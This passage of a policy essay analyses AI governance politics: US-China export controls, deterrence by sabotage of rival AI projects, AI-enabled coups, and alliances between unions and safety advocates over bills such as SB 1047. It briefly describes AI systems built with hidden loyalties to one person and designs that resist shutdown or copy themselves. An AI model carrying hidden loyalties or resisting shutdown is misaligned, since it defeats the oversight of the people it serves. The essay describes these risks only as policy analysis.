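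Forethought, a research group, has suggested a way for middle powers to gain from American success. They would help the United States stay ahead of China while their help is still useful, in return for guarantees that a superintelligence, once built, would refuse to be used to crush them. This is meant to address the commitment problem, because an American president could break a written promise after the allies had lost their leverage, but a system trained to refuse might still refuse. The allies would need to inspect the system to be sure of that. A related idea is to put American data centres where the allies could easily attack them, so that they could still retaliate if the United States broke its promise.

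Others advise countries to give up on building frontier AI and focus on using AI well. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting AI to their own governments and economies. Leicht has since argued for a joint frontier project among allied democracies, costing about $500 billion over four years. Reed, who interviewed him in June 2026, reports that Leicht thinks it probably won't happen. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists committing fully to one superpower as one option.

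Political interest in restraint is growing faster than agreement on a method. At the United Nations in September 2026, several world leaders called for reining in the race to superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against that race, welcomed the calls in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) but asked for practical solutions. The following month, Canadian foreign-policy experts urged Canada and the EU to draw up a Middle Power Charter, and Tapscott (2026) argued in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* that it should cover AI governance. Declarations like these are easy to make and risk no retaliation, so they will probably be most of what middle powers produce.

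### Why the United States and China steer

A country in close competition can't block AI at home without helping its rival. Russia learned a similar lesson about railways in the Crimean War. But competition also gives a government reasons to control who else uses its technology, and both leading powers exercised such control in 2026.

On 16 October 2026 China published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. The draft could also restrict exports of models with certain world-leading capabilities, or with 2 trillion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At least two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max,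 already exceed 2 trillion parameters.

The draft leaves companies plenty of room to do business. It does not cover access through programming interfaces, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports, so a company in Brazil could still pay to use a restricted model running in China. Within a week, according to a state-linked account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. The state newspaper Global Times stresses in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that companies can still export restricted technologies if they comply with the rules. Officials had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu beforehand, Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) noted in July.

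Chinese companies may still develop AI and earn money from it abroad, but the state gains more say over who can run the most capable models on their own computers. Foreign customers who use a Chinese model over the internet also depend on Beijing's continued permission, much as users of Mythos depended on Washington's.

The commerce ministry said the measures would prevent misuse and ensure "that AI remains under human control". A check before release would reduce a real risk, because nobody can recall a dangerous model after its developer has published it. But export rules do nothing about an accident inside China, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to danger, since a smaller model trained for hacking could do more harm than a larger one trained to write advertisements. The American order in June had the same weakness because it restricted users by nationality, although an American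 criminal could have been as dangerous as a foreign one.

The two governments have also begun to talk about risks they share. After a summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. PBS News reports that they have made progress on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system could help even enemies. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by mistake, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack.

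Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury secretary says both leaders wanted people involved in every military decision that uses AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how this would work. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour would satisfy the wording of the agreement. At the same meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Rachman concluded that "nothing of significance was agreed" at the summit.

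So far the two powers have agreed only on measures that do not slow their AI race. Both would benefit from fewer accidents, and neither has to give up models or chips or delay its research.

Some Americans think the rivalry with China could make domestic safety rules easier to pass. McGuire argues that denying China American chips and models would widen the US lead enough to leave time for testing at home. This is plausible if the lead grows. But if the US government believes it is only months ahead, its own companies will tell it that testing takes too long. Export controls also give China more reason to develop its own supplies.

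### Deterrence by sabotage

A state can also try to block AI in another country. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rival states will deter one another from racing to superintelligence, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

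Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and harm everyone. A rival that saw such a project nearing success would therefore try to stop it. It could begin with spying, then corrupt the model's training through a cyberattack, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Knowing this, each state would hold back from seeking dominance. The three think that states can already do much of this damage, and they want governments to make the threat clearer and keep it from escalating into war. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *New proposal to prevent catastrophic escalation* presented their paper to policymakers as a call to action.

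Whether the threat is credible depends on what the rival believes. Suppose the rival would lose 1,000 units of value if its enemy dominated it, and 50 units if it attempted sabotage, including the risk of war. If sabotage always worked, the rival would attack any project that it gave more than a 5% chance of achieving dominance. If sabotage worked half the time, that threshold would rise to 10%. A government that thought superintelligence was decades away would not attack.

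The comparison with nuclear weapons is also imperfect. Missile silos and test explosions are hard to hide, but a breakthrough in training methods may exist only on a company's computers. A rival might notice it too late, or attack a harmless project by mistake. Developers can spread the work over many sites and keep copies of their models, so an attack might delay them by only a few months and start a war. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, the time between a visible warning and an unbeatable lead could be very short.

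Other analysts also start from the belief that superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, but they conclude that cooperation would serve each side's selfish interest. They argue that racing to build it would invite an attack by the rival, and that the winner could still lose control of the system or hand unchecked power to a few people at home. Cooperation would require each side to be able to verify what the other was doing, through inspections close enough to catch cheating without revealing the secrets that make cheating worthwhile.

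Even if deterrence works, it protects the public only from projects that rivals can see and fear. Neither China nor the United States would risk a war over a model that made fraud easier or helped a small group make a virus.

### Do AI companies threaten governments?

AI companies may one day be able to bargain with states as equals. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a worst case in which a few companies control much of the world's mental labour. They could then deny a country access to critical software, in something like a national strike. A finance ministry that had replaced its analysts with one company's AI would find it hard to tax that company.

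Events in 2026 suggested that the US government still had power over AI developers. It shut off two of the world's most capable models with one order, and their developer complied. Earlier that year, the Defense Department had demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. The company refused to drop its ban on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which could also lose it business with defence contractors, and Anthropic sued.

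The dispute was about who sets the terms for military AI, and the government was opposing a private company's safety rule. It could do so because OpenAI and others were willing to sell it models. If one developer had been far ahead of the rest, the army would have had to choose between worse software and that developer's conditions.

Trump's public statements on AI shifted back and forth during the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Reuters reported that a month later he told reporters he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. In Shenzhen he again opposed robust regulation.

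These statements don't suggest that Trump fears losing power to AI companies. His stated worry about guardrails was China, and voters' dislike of AI gave him a reason to sound more cautious before and after the November elections. Putting an intelligence chief in charge of the task force suggests the White House sees advanced AI largely as a security matter. That view could lead to closer state control of the developers, which would strengthen the government's position and might or might not make the models safer.

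### What AI can do for a ruler

There is good evidence that some AI improves a ruler's chance of survival, though Acemoglu and Robinson's models assume that new technology never does. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest in China with nearly 3 million government contracts. After unrest, local police bought more facial recognition software and cameras. To test whether the purchases worked, the study used changes in the weather, since people protest more on dry days. In places that had bought more of the technology, good weather led to fewer protests than it did elsewhere.

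Companies that won these contracts also produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for private customers. An autocrat who buys surveillance can therefore get more security and more growth from the same purchase, whereas Tsar Nicholas I had to choose between the two when deciding whether to build railways.

Acemoglu and Robinson's first formula shows how this affects a ruler's decision. Suppose AI raises a ruler's chance of keeping power from 70% to 85%, and the other figures are the same as before (T = 1, M = 0.25, G = 0.5). The political replacement effect is then a gain for the ruler instead of a loss, and the left side of the formula becomes −0.15 + 0.25 − 0.425 = −0.325. The ruler would therefore adopt AI even if blocking it were free.

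A chatbot that answers any question is less obviously useful to a censor than facial recognition, which is a narrow technology. So China has kept out most Western chatbots and requires domestic ones to follow rules on political content. A ruler can encourage the use of AI for surveillance while restricting chatbots that give citizens information.

Democratic governments can also buy data for surveillance. McGuire notes that American agencies can purchase citizens' location records, financial transactions and browsing history without a warrant, and that AI now makes it cheap to analyse all of this data. A government that benefits from this surveillance will be slow to forbid it.

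Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) observes that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. More advanced AI systems loyal to one person could do those jobs, so a ruler would no longer need these people's cooperation. A company's chief executive might gain similar power by building hidden loyalties into AI systems that the army later bought. Forethought stresses that this would take much more capable AI than existed in 2025. It recommends that governments buy from several independent suppliers, audit models for hidden loyalties and let no single person command too many military systems.

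If Forethought is right, the ruler's own supporters will be the political losers in a dictatorship. A president may keep a general in command because he needs the general's soldiers. He can promise to keep the general on after autonomous weapons arrive, but the general will then have no soldiers with whom to enforce the promise. Generals and senior officials therefore have a selfish reason to insist on human control of weapons, and their resistance would make a coup harder. Ordinary citizens are in a similar position. Carvalho argues that elites who no longer need workers or soldiers would have little incentive to pay for a basic income, even if they had promised one.

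### What politicians say about AI and work

Most elected politicians talk about AI as something to encourage. In the parliamentary speeches on AI and work that Chueri and Törnberg collected, promotion and investment made up 55.2% of the remedies mentioned, more than twice the share of regulation and restriction. Members of governing parties were more likely than opposition members to present AI as an opportunity, and opposition members leaned more towards regulation, after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for party family, country and year.

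Holding office may cause this difference, since ministers are held responsible for economic growth and buy technology for public services. The comparison can't prove this, because parties that win elections may differ in other ways from those that lose. Still, an opposition party that attacks AI will probably soften its position once it is in government and has to fund hospitals.

The party families differ most over what AI means for work. Radical-left politicians called it a threat in roughly nine in ten of their speeches that took a clear view, while liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right politicians described opportunities in 80–86% of theirs. Politicians in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy leaned more towards seeing AI as a threat, and those in the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany towards seeing it as an opportunity.

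The largest share of politicians' discussion of regulation, 36.1%, was about protecting copyright, creative work and the media. Safeguards against job loss made up 27.2%, and workplace algorithms, platform work and human oversight together made up only 13.0%. This fits the pattern among industries, where publishers and record companies had organised long before AI threatened them. Call-centre workers have far more jobs at stake but much less help in parliament.

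Well below 1% of parliamentary speech is about AI and work, though the share of AI debate about work rose from 18.0% in 2023 to 33.8% in early 2026. Politicians' positions could change quickly if unemployment rose. The speeches show only what politicians say in public about work, so they are not evidence of military plans or of what rulers fear from their own security services.

### Which governments will block, steer or promote

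The framework explains how governments behave at home better than its own cases might suggest, provided it accounts for AI strengthening a ruler as well as weakening one. Few governments currently expect to lose power because of AI, many expect to tax it or use it, and those with a strong rival fear falling behind. Outright blocking by national governments is therefore likely to be rare.

| Government | Most likely course | What could change it |
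|---|---|---|
| United States | Promote development, ration foreign access, accept limited safety rules | A disaster, or large job losses before an election |
| China | Promote domestic AI, control exports and political content | Signs that AI helps people organise against the party |
| European Union | Steer through market rules while subsidising its own industry | American threats over trade or military protection |
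| Japan and South Korea | Promote industrial AI and stay close to Washington | Another sudden loss of access to American models |
| Philippines | Promote adoption and retraining | Mass layoffs in outsourcing |
| Insecure autocracies | Buy surveillance, restrict chatbots | A coup or uprising that uses AI |

There is perhaps an 85% chance that China will adopt some version of its export controls by the end of 2027, since its companies have had time to adapt and the state gives up little. There is about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 the United States will again cut off most foreign users from a leading model for at least a few weeks. More capable models will give officials stronger reasons to do this, though the companies that make them will lobby hard against losing so many customers.

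A verified agreement between the United States and China to limit frontier model development has perhaps a 7% chance by the same date. A treaty among middle powers that imposes real trade penalties on either superpower has less than a 3% chance. Both would become much more likely after a serious accident that several governments blamed on AI, because leaders would then weigh the danger to their own countries against the fear of falling behind.

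This account would be hard to reconcile with a secure government banning advanced AI at home despite a strong foreign rival, or with an autocrat refusing cheap surveillance to protect police jobs. If middle powers stayed united through a year of American retaliation, that would show that shared leverage is more effective than the Dutch case suggests.

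## How do threatened groups and AI safety advocates work together?

Since 2024, American labour unions and AI safety advocates have backed each other's bills and signed each other's letters. The unions mainly want to protect jobs and working conditions, while the advocates, who include researchers and campaign groups such as Encode and the Future of Life Institute, mainly want to prevent disasters caused by very capable models. Neither group has much chance of passing a strict law on its own if the AI industry opposes it.

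### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described alliances like this in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator. While reviewing costly regulations in an earlier government job, he was surprised to find companies that feared losing them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* compares these companies to the bootleggers who supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists wanted the laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close one day a week.

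The Baptists gave politicians a reason for the law that they could defend in public. Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* doubts that the bootleggers' financial interest would have been enough to get the law passed. But campaigns also need money, and the bootleggers could put some of their expected profits into politics. Yandle's 1999 follow-up, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, concluded that lasting regulation of this kind needs both groups. The Baptists also watch for violations after the law passes, so the bootleggers don't have to.

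The group that profits usually cares more about the details. Bootleggers wanted a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not on drinking it, because a drinking ban would have lost them money. Yandle's best example is a 1977 US law that required every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned cleaner coal from the western states, to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from smoke. Environmental groups mostly welcomed the law. So did producers of dirty eastern coal, who would have lost customers if plants could have met a pollution limit by switching to western coal.

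A rule requiring a licensed person to approve an AI system's decisions resembles the scrubber rule because it prescribes a method instead of limiting errors. Yandle's theory predicts that unions will push for such rules and that safety advocates, who care more about the principle, will often accept them.

One objection is that the theory puts people into two separate groups, while a union member can hold both motives. A nurse may fear losing her job to a triage program and also have seen the program send home a patient with sepsis. Bootleggers had no such concern for drinkers. Actors have lost work to digital copies of themselves, and some have been victims of fake pornography made with the same technology. Having money at stake is not a reason to discount these groups' warnings. A group's choices when its two aims conflict are more informative than its financial stake, for example whether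 the nurses would accept a better program that needed fewer of them.

### A bill that needs 51 votes

Suppose a legislature of 100 members is considering a bill that would make developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. The bill needs 51 votes to pass. Safety advocates can bring 35 votes and unions 25, and the other 40 members side with the developers. Together, the advocates and unions have 60 votes, nine more than they need.

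The bill can't pass without the unions' support, so they can ask for something in return, such as a requirement that an accountant sign any company accounts prepared by AI. If the advocates value the testing rule at 10 and put the harm from the accountants' rule at 4, they still gain 6 by agreeing. In principle, they would accept any demand whose harm they put below 10.

The vote count also limits what the unions can ask for. If the accountants' rule drives away five of the advocates' 35 members, the bill passes with 55 votes. If a tougher demand drove away ten, the bill would fail with 50, and both allies would get nothing. In the US Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate, the alliance would need all 60 of its votes.

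Developers can defeat the bill by drawing away ten of the 25 union votes. Suppose the tests would cost them $300 million a year, and a performers' union with ten votes would drop its support for the bill in exchange for a contract that pays its members whenever a model imitates their voices. If the contract costs $40 million a year, the developers save $260 million a year by signing it, while the other unions and the safety advocates get nothing.

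The commitment problem also puts the performers at risk, because the developers have less reason to renew the contract once the testing bill is dead. The performers could insist on a law instead, but that would need 51 votes, and the developers' 40 allies and the performers' 10 add up to only 50.

The developers could also make a deal with the safety advocates. Together they have 75 votes, enough to pass a mild testing law that also stops states from regulating AI. Any two of the three groups have a majority, so the group left out can try to split the other two by offering one of them better terms. The alliance between unions and safety advocates could therefore break up despite having 60 votes.

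### The actors and SB 1047

The alliance's first big test was SB 1047, a California bill covering the most expensive AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action. Their statement after the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), lists five labour organisations among the bill's supporters, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Iron Workers and the state labour federation.

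The bill offered these unions nothing on jobs. It dealt with testing, safeguards and liability for disasters, and its main provision for workers protected whistleblowers at AI companies. This doesn't fit Yandle's prediction that the side that profits shapes the details. In its letter to Newsom, SAG-AFTRA discussed cyberattacks and biological weapons, then described the fake pornography and stolen likenesses that its own members had suffered. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) suggests that the union and the women's groups that joined it saw strategic value in the coalition. They were also backing other bills that addressed their own concerns more directly.

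One of those bills was AB 2602, which restricts contracts that let a studio replace a performer with a digital replica. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator called it one of the union's top legislative priorities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024). Newsom signed it and a second replica bill in September 2024 beside the union's president, Fran Drescher, as a photograph published by SAG-AFTRA shows. He vetoed SB 1047 later that month.

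The union got its own laws, while Newsom vetoed the bill its allies wanted. This resembles the separate deal in the vote example, but there is no evidence that Newsom asked the union for anything in return. A concession divides an alliance only if the group that receives it stops helping its partners, and the union kept campaigning. Drescher joined more than 125 people from the entertainment industry in a letter urging Newsom to sign SB 1047, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

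The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. The Assembly's 48 votes were six short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, so the developers who opposed the bill had to persuade only Governor Newsom, who vetoed it. In 2025 Newsom signed a narrower frontier safety law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

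### Unions put pressure on Newsom

Newsom may run for president in 2028, and unions have used this to pressure him. On 4 February 2026 the president of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, came to Sacramento with the heads of its branches in Iowa, Nevada, Georgia and North Carolina. Some of these states vote early in presidential primaries or want to. Bloomberg Law's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026) reports that they said he would have to be tougher on the technology industry if he wanted their support. Iowa's union leader warned him to expect questions about his record from voters there, according to the Mountain View Voice.

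AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI* presented the event as a call for "AI Safety Guardrails", but none of the state federation's requests would make a frontier model less dangerous. San Jose Inside's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI* lists them as limits on managers' use of predictive AI, advance notice of job cuts linked to AI, and curbs on workplace surveillance.

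Newsom signed laws on all three subjects that September, after legislators had weakened them. The unions' threat probably helped, though the laws had also become cheaper for employers and AI had become less popular. The threat was to his hopes of higher office, which is close to the political replacement effect, except that it came from the unions rather than the technology.

### What the joint texts ask for

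The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 has the broadest support of the alliance's documents. The Future of Life Institute coordinated it through workshops, and the coalition ratified it in New Orleans that January. According to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the organisers invited unions, religious groups and other civil-society organisations, and deliberately left out industry leaders such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

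*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute among the supporters, along with the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. The longer list of endorsers published with the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) includes Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign to stop the development of superintelligence. Daron Acemoglu also signed.

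Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counts 34 principles, but the published text of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33. Seven of them concern human control, and four of those would be frontier safety rules if a government adopted them:

- a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support
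- an off-switch for powerful systems
- a ban on designs that can copy or improve themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction
- independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that might be hard to control.

Two more principles partly concern frontier safety, because they call for independent safety standards and for criminal penalties when executives cause catastrophic harm.

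The only principle that mentions work says that decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society need democratic support. Another calls for AI's benefits to be shared broadly. A third requires AI systems that perform functions in medicine, law, finance or therapy to meet the same duties as people in those professions, a requirement that assumes AI will do some of that work. The unions' fears are clearer in the preamble, which warns of people losing their place "in most jobs and decision-making roles".

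Signing committed the unions to little, because endorsers agree only with the "spirit" of the principles. In the institute's poll of 1,004 likely voters, 80% supported the declaration's general approach. But the poll compared that approach with fast progress under few rules, and its published results don't show whether people would accept higher prices or slower medical research in return. The poll is better evidence that voters like the idea of human control than that they would support any particular law.

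Unions and AI safety groups both signed a letter to Congress in spring 2026. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists 42 signatories. They include the AFL-CIO, large unions of service and public employees, and three groups that work on AI safety: Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute, which joined after the letter had gone to Congress.

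Their main requests were that Congress set a baseline of protection centred on workers, that a new House Democratic commission on AI listen to members who know about labour, and that states remain free to pass stronger laws. None of these concerned frontier safety, although the signatories cited polls showing support for "AI safety measures" as evidence that the public was on their side. The safety groups were in effect returning the support unions had given them over SB 1047.

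### A frontier safety bill that both allies opposed

Threatened groups and AI safety advocates are most firmly united in opposing federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. Both unions and safety advocates have won most of their AI laws in the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. When the proposed ban returned that November, AFL-CIO (2025) told representatives that it would leave states unable "to safeguard workers and the general public".

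The Great American AI Act put more strain on the alliance because it offered safety advocates something they wanted. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft in June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, the bill would protect whistleblowers and require frontier developers to report to the government and undergo audits by outside experts. In exchange, it would override certain state AI laws for three years.

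More than 130 groups asked Congress to reject the draft, as Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) reports. Their full letter, Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, makes this its central demand because of the draft's preemption provisions. The signatories praised the audit provisions but wanted Congress to pass them separately.

Their most substantial argument was about the draft's distinction between developing AI and deploying it. The draft's supporters said that states would lose only the power to regulate development and could still regulate deployment. The signatories replied that a company can reliably stop a model from explaining how to build a biological weapon only by training it differently, which is development. A developer could therefore challenge almost any state rule about how a model behaves, and a state with a small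 legal budget might give up. This is a convincing warning about lawsuits, though courts might read the distinction more narrowly.

The signatories listed harms to children, fake sexual images, weapons, cyberattacks and bias, but did not mention job losses from AI. The heads of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions were more direct in their own public statement, AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, where they called the bill a giveaway to the industry "at the expense of American workers". An economist who worked on regulation under several administrations found in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) that which moral arguments succeed depends greatly on who is in power. Child safety appeals to both American parties, so it is a sensible argument for a union to put first.

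| Text | Requests on frontier safety | Requests on work |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Nearly all of the bill | Whistleblower protection at AI companies |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Four of 33 principles, and two more in part | One principle names work |
| Letter on workers, spring 2026 | None | Two of three, with the third on state powers |
| Letter against the Great American AI Act, June 2026 | None of its own; it asks Congress to consider the audits separately | None of its own |

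Safety advocates gave up more than the unions by opposing the draft, since federal audits would have covered every large American developer. But some of them thought the draft was too weak to justify preempting state laws. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The signatories also noted that the draft would not keep a dangerous product off the market.

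The draft resembles the deal between developers and safety advocates in the vote example, but it didn't satisfy enough of either group. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, labour and civil society groups. There is perhaps a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 Congress will pass a law combining frontier safety rules with limits on state AI laws. If such a law required testing before release, more safety groups would be tempted to accept it, and the unions would have fewer allies in fighting it.

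### Leading the Future and its opponents

AI companies and investors have tried to influence legislators through elections. Their largest political network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It works through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. The network supports light regulation and one national set of rules. Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

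The network modeled itself on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent heavily against its critics in 2024. If legislators fear being targeted in the same way, the network can influence them without spending its money. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* reports that in late 2025 threats of such spending, together with pressure from Washington, seemed able to stop new state laws. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, dropped a broad AI bill.

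Two former members of Congress, one from each party, responded by founding two super PACs and Public First, a nonprofit that supports stronger AI rules. *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* (Urwin) reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred its money from being spent on elections, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

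Anthropic fits partly into both of Yandle's groups. It warns of disasters, and it also competes with the companies whose executives and investors fund the other side. Critics accuse it of seeking rules that would hold back competitors. The company replies that its proposals apply only to developers earning more than $500 million a year. That threshold would exempt start-ups but not mid-sized competitors.

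The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's frontier safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a friendlier candidate.

After that the industry became more cautious. Sledge calculates that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won.

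AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Cryptocurrency groups accounted for most of that money, so the count is weak evidence about AI groups alone. Most Republicans in close races lost, whether Leading the Future or Public First backed them, which suggests that party mattered more than AI policy.

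Even so, the threat is much weaker than it was. Fiefia, who beat a state senator supported by Leading the Future, now plans to revive his bill. Technology lobbyists have begun asking states for consistent rules instead of no rules. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and even a small part of that could affect a state legislative race.

### A safe model that replaces workers

Suppose a developer releases a model that does bookkeeping for a tenth of what bookkeepers charge. Independent testers find that it can't help anyone make a weapon, doesn't deceive its users and shuts down when told to. Most safety advocates would not object to its release, but it could harm a union of office workers more than any other model released that year.

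An AI system can also be dangerous without threatening many jobs. For example, a company might build a model that is very good at breaking into computers and use it only for its own research. Safety advocates would want inspectors on site, but because nobody outside the company would lose a job to the model, unions would probably just sign a letter of support and lobby on other issues.

The two sides also disagree about some rules that require a human to make decisions. Safety advocates want people to be able to stop a dangerous system, but they have no general reason to want a person to approve every insurance claim. Where AI makes fewer mistakes without a human, as robotaxis seem to on city streets, an advocate who wants fewer injuries should oppose the rule that a drivers' union wants.

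The interests of threatened groups and AI safety advocates are closest on superintelligence. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, says it could by definition replace every human job, so a ban would serve both unions and safety advocates. But most of the jobs at risk in the next few years are threatened by much less capable systems, which such a ban would allow. As those systems spread, unions will have to decide how much effort to put into rules that don't protect their members' jobs, and developers will have more reason to offer unions separate deals.

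## Does this resistance strengthen safety rules or capture them?

Scholars of regulation have argued about how to tell whether a bill will protect the public or only its supporters, because a list of those supporters isn't enough to tell.

### How to recognise capture

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the best-known account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually wants regulation, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026), not to protect the public, as many people assumed. A government can give a group subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or fix prices, and the group provides votes and campaign money in return. Stigler's examples included butter producers who wanted to suppress margarine and construction unions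 that used building codes against labour-saving materials.

Small groups often win these contests because each member has a lot at stake. Suppose a rule costs ten million people $3 a year each and gives 5,000 professionals $6,000 each. The total is $30 million on both sides, but only the professionals have a reason to hire a lobbyist.

This explains why a profession would want a protective rule, but it may also want a rule that works. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, therefore argues in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which Carpenter edited with David Moss, that anyone who alleges capture must say what the public interest requires, show that the rule departs from it in the group's favour, and show that the group's own efforts caused the departure. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Carpenter for the point that a match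 between a rule and a group's wishes does not prove capture.

That test is hard to meet, as AB 1979 shows. The California Nurses Association sponsored the law, so the association's efforts are easy to prove, and the law makes it harder to replace nurses with cheaper assistants. But nobody has measured whether patients would be safer without the law, so the case for calling it capture is incomplete.

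Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule, from weak capture, where a group has skewed a rule in its favor but the rule still does more good than harm. Any capture in California's job laws is probably weak so far, since legislators removed most of the provisions that would have cost employers much. Capture can also loosen rules, when companies persuade a regulator to require less of them.

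Dickinson draws a broader conclusion from Stigler. He argues that legislators should mostly rely on general law, such as the rules on fraud and negligence, because the largest technology companies will shape any law written for a new technology. This is reasonable for harms that a court can remedy afterwards, but it works badly for an engineered epidemic, since no developer could pay for the damage and many of the victims would be dead.

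### What resistance could add

Threatened groups could make AI safer by supplying votes for frontier safety rules, lobbying against developers, and slowing the spread of AI while researchers learn about its dangers.

Extra votes would matter most in Congress. In California, SB 1047 passed easily and fell only to Governor Newsom's veto.

Lobbying may be the unions' larger contribution to safety rules, especially against federal preemption. If Congress had passed the ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, Newsom would have achieved little by signing SB 53, California's frontier safety law, a few months later. But unions can't take much of the credit, because the ban would probably have failed without them. The Senate rejected it 99–1, and eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans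 among its opponents.

The value of delay is harder to judge, because it postpones AI's benefits as well as its harms.

### When is it worth waiting?

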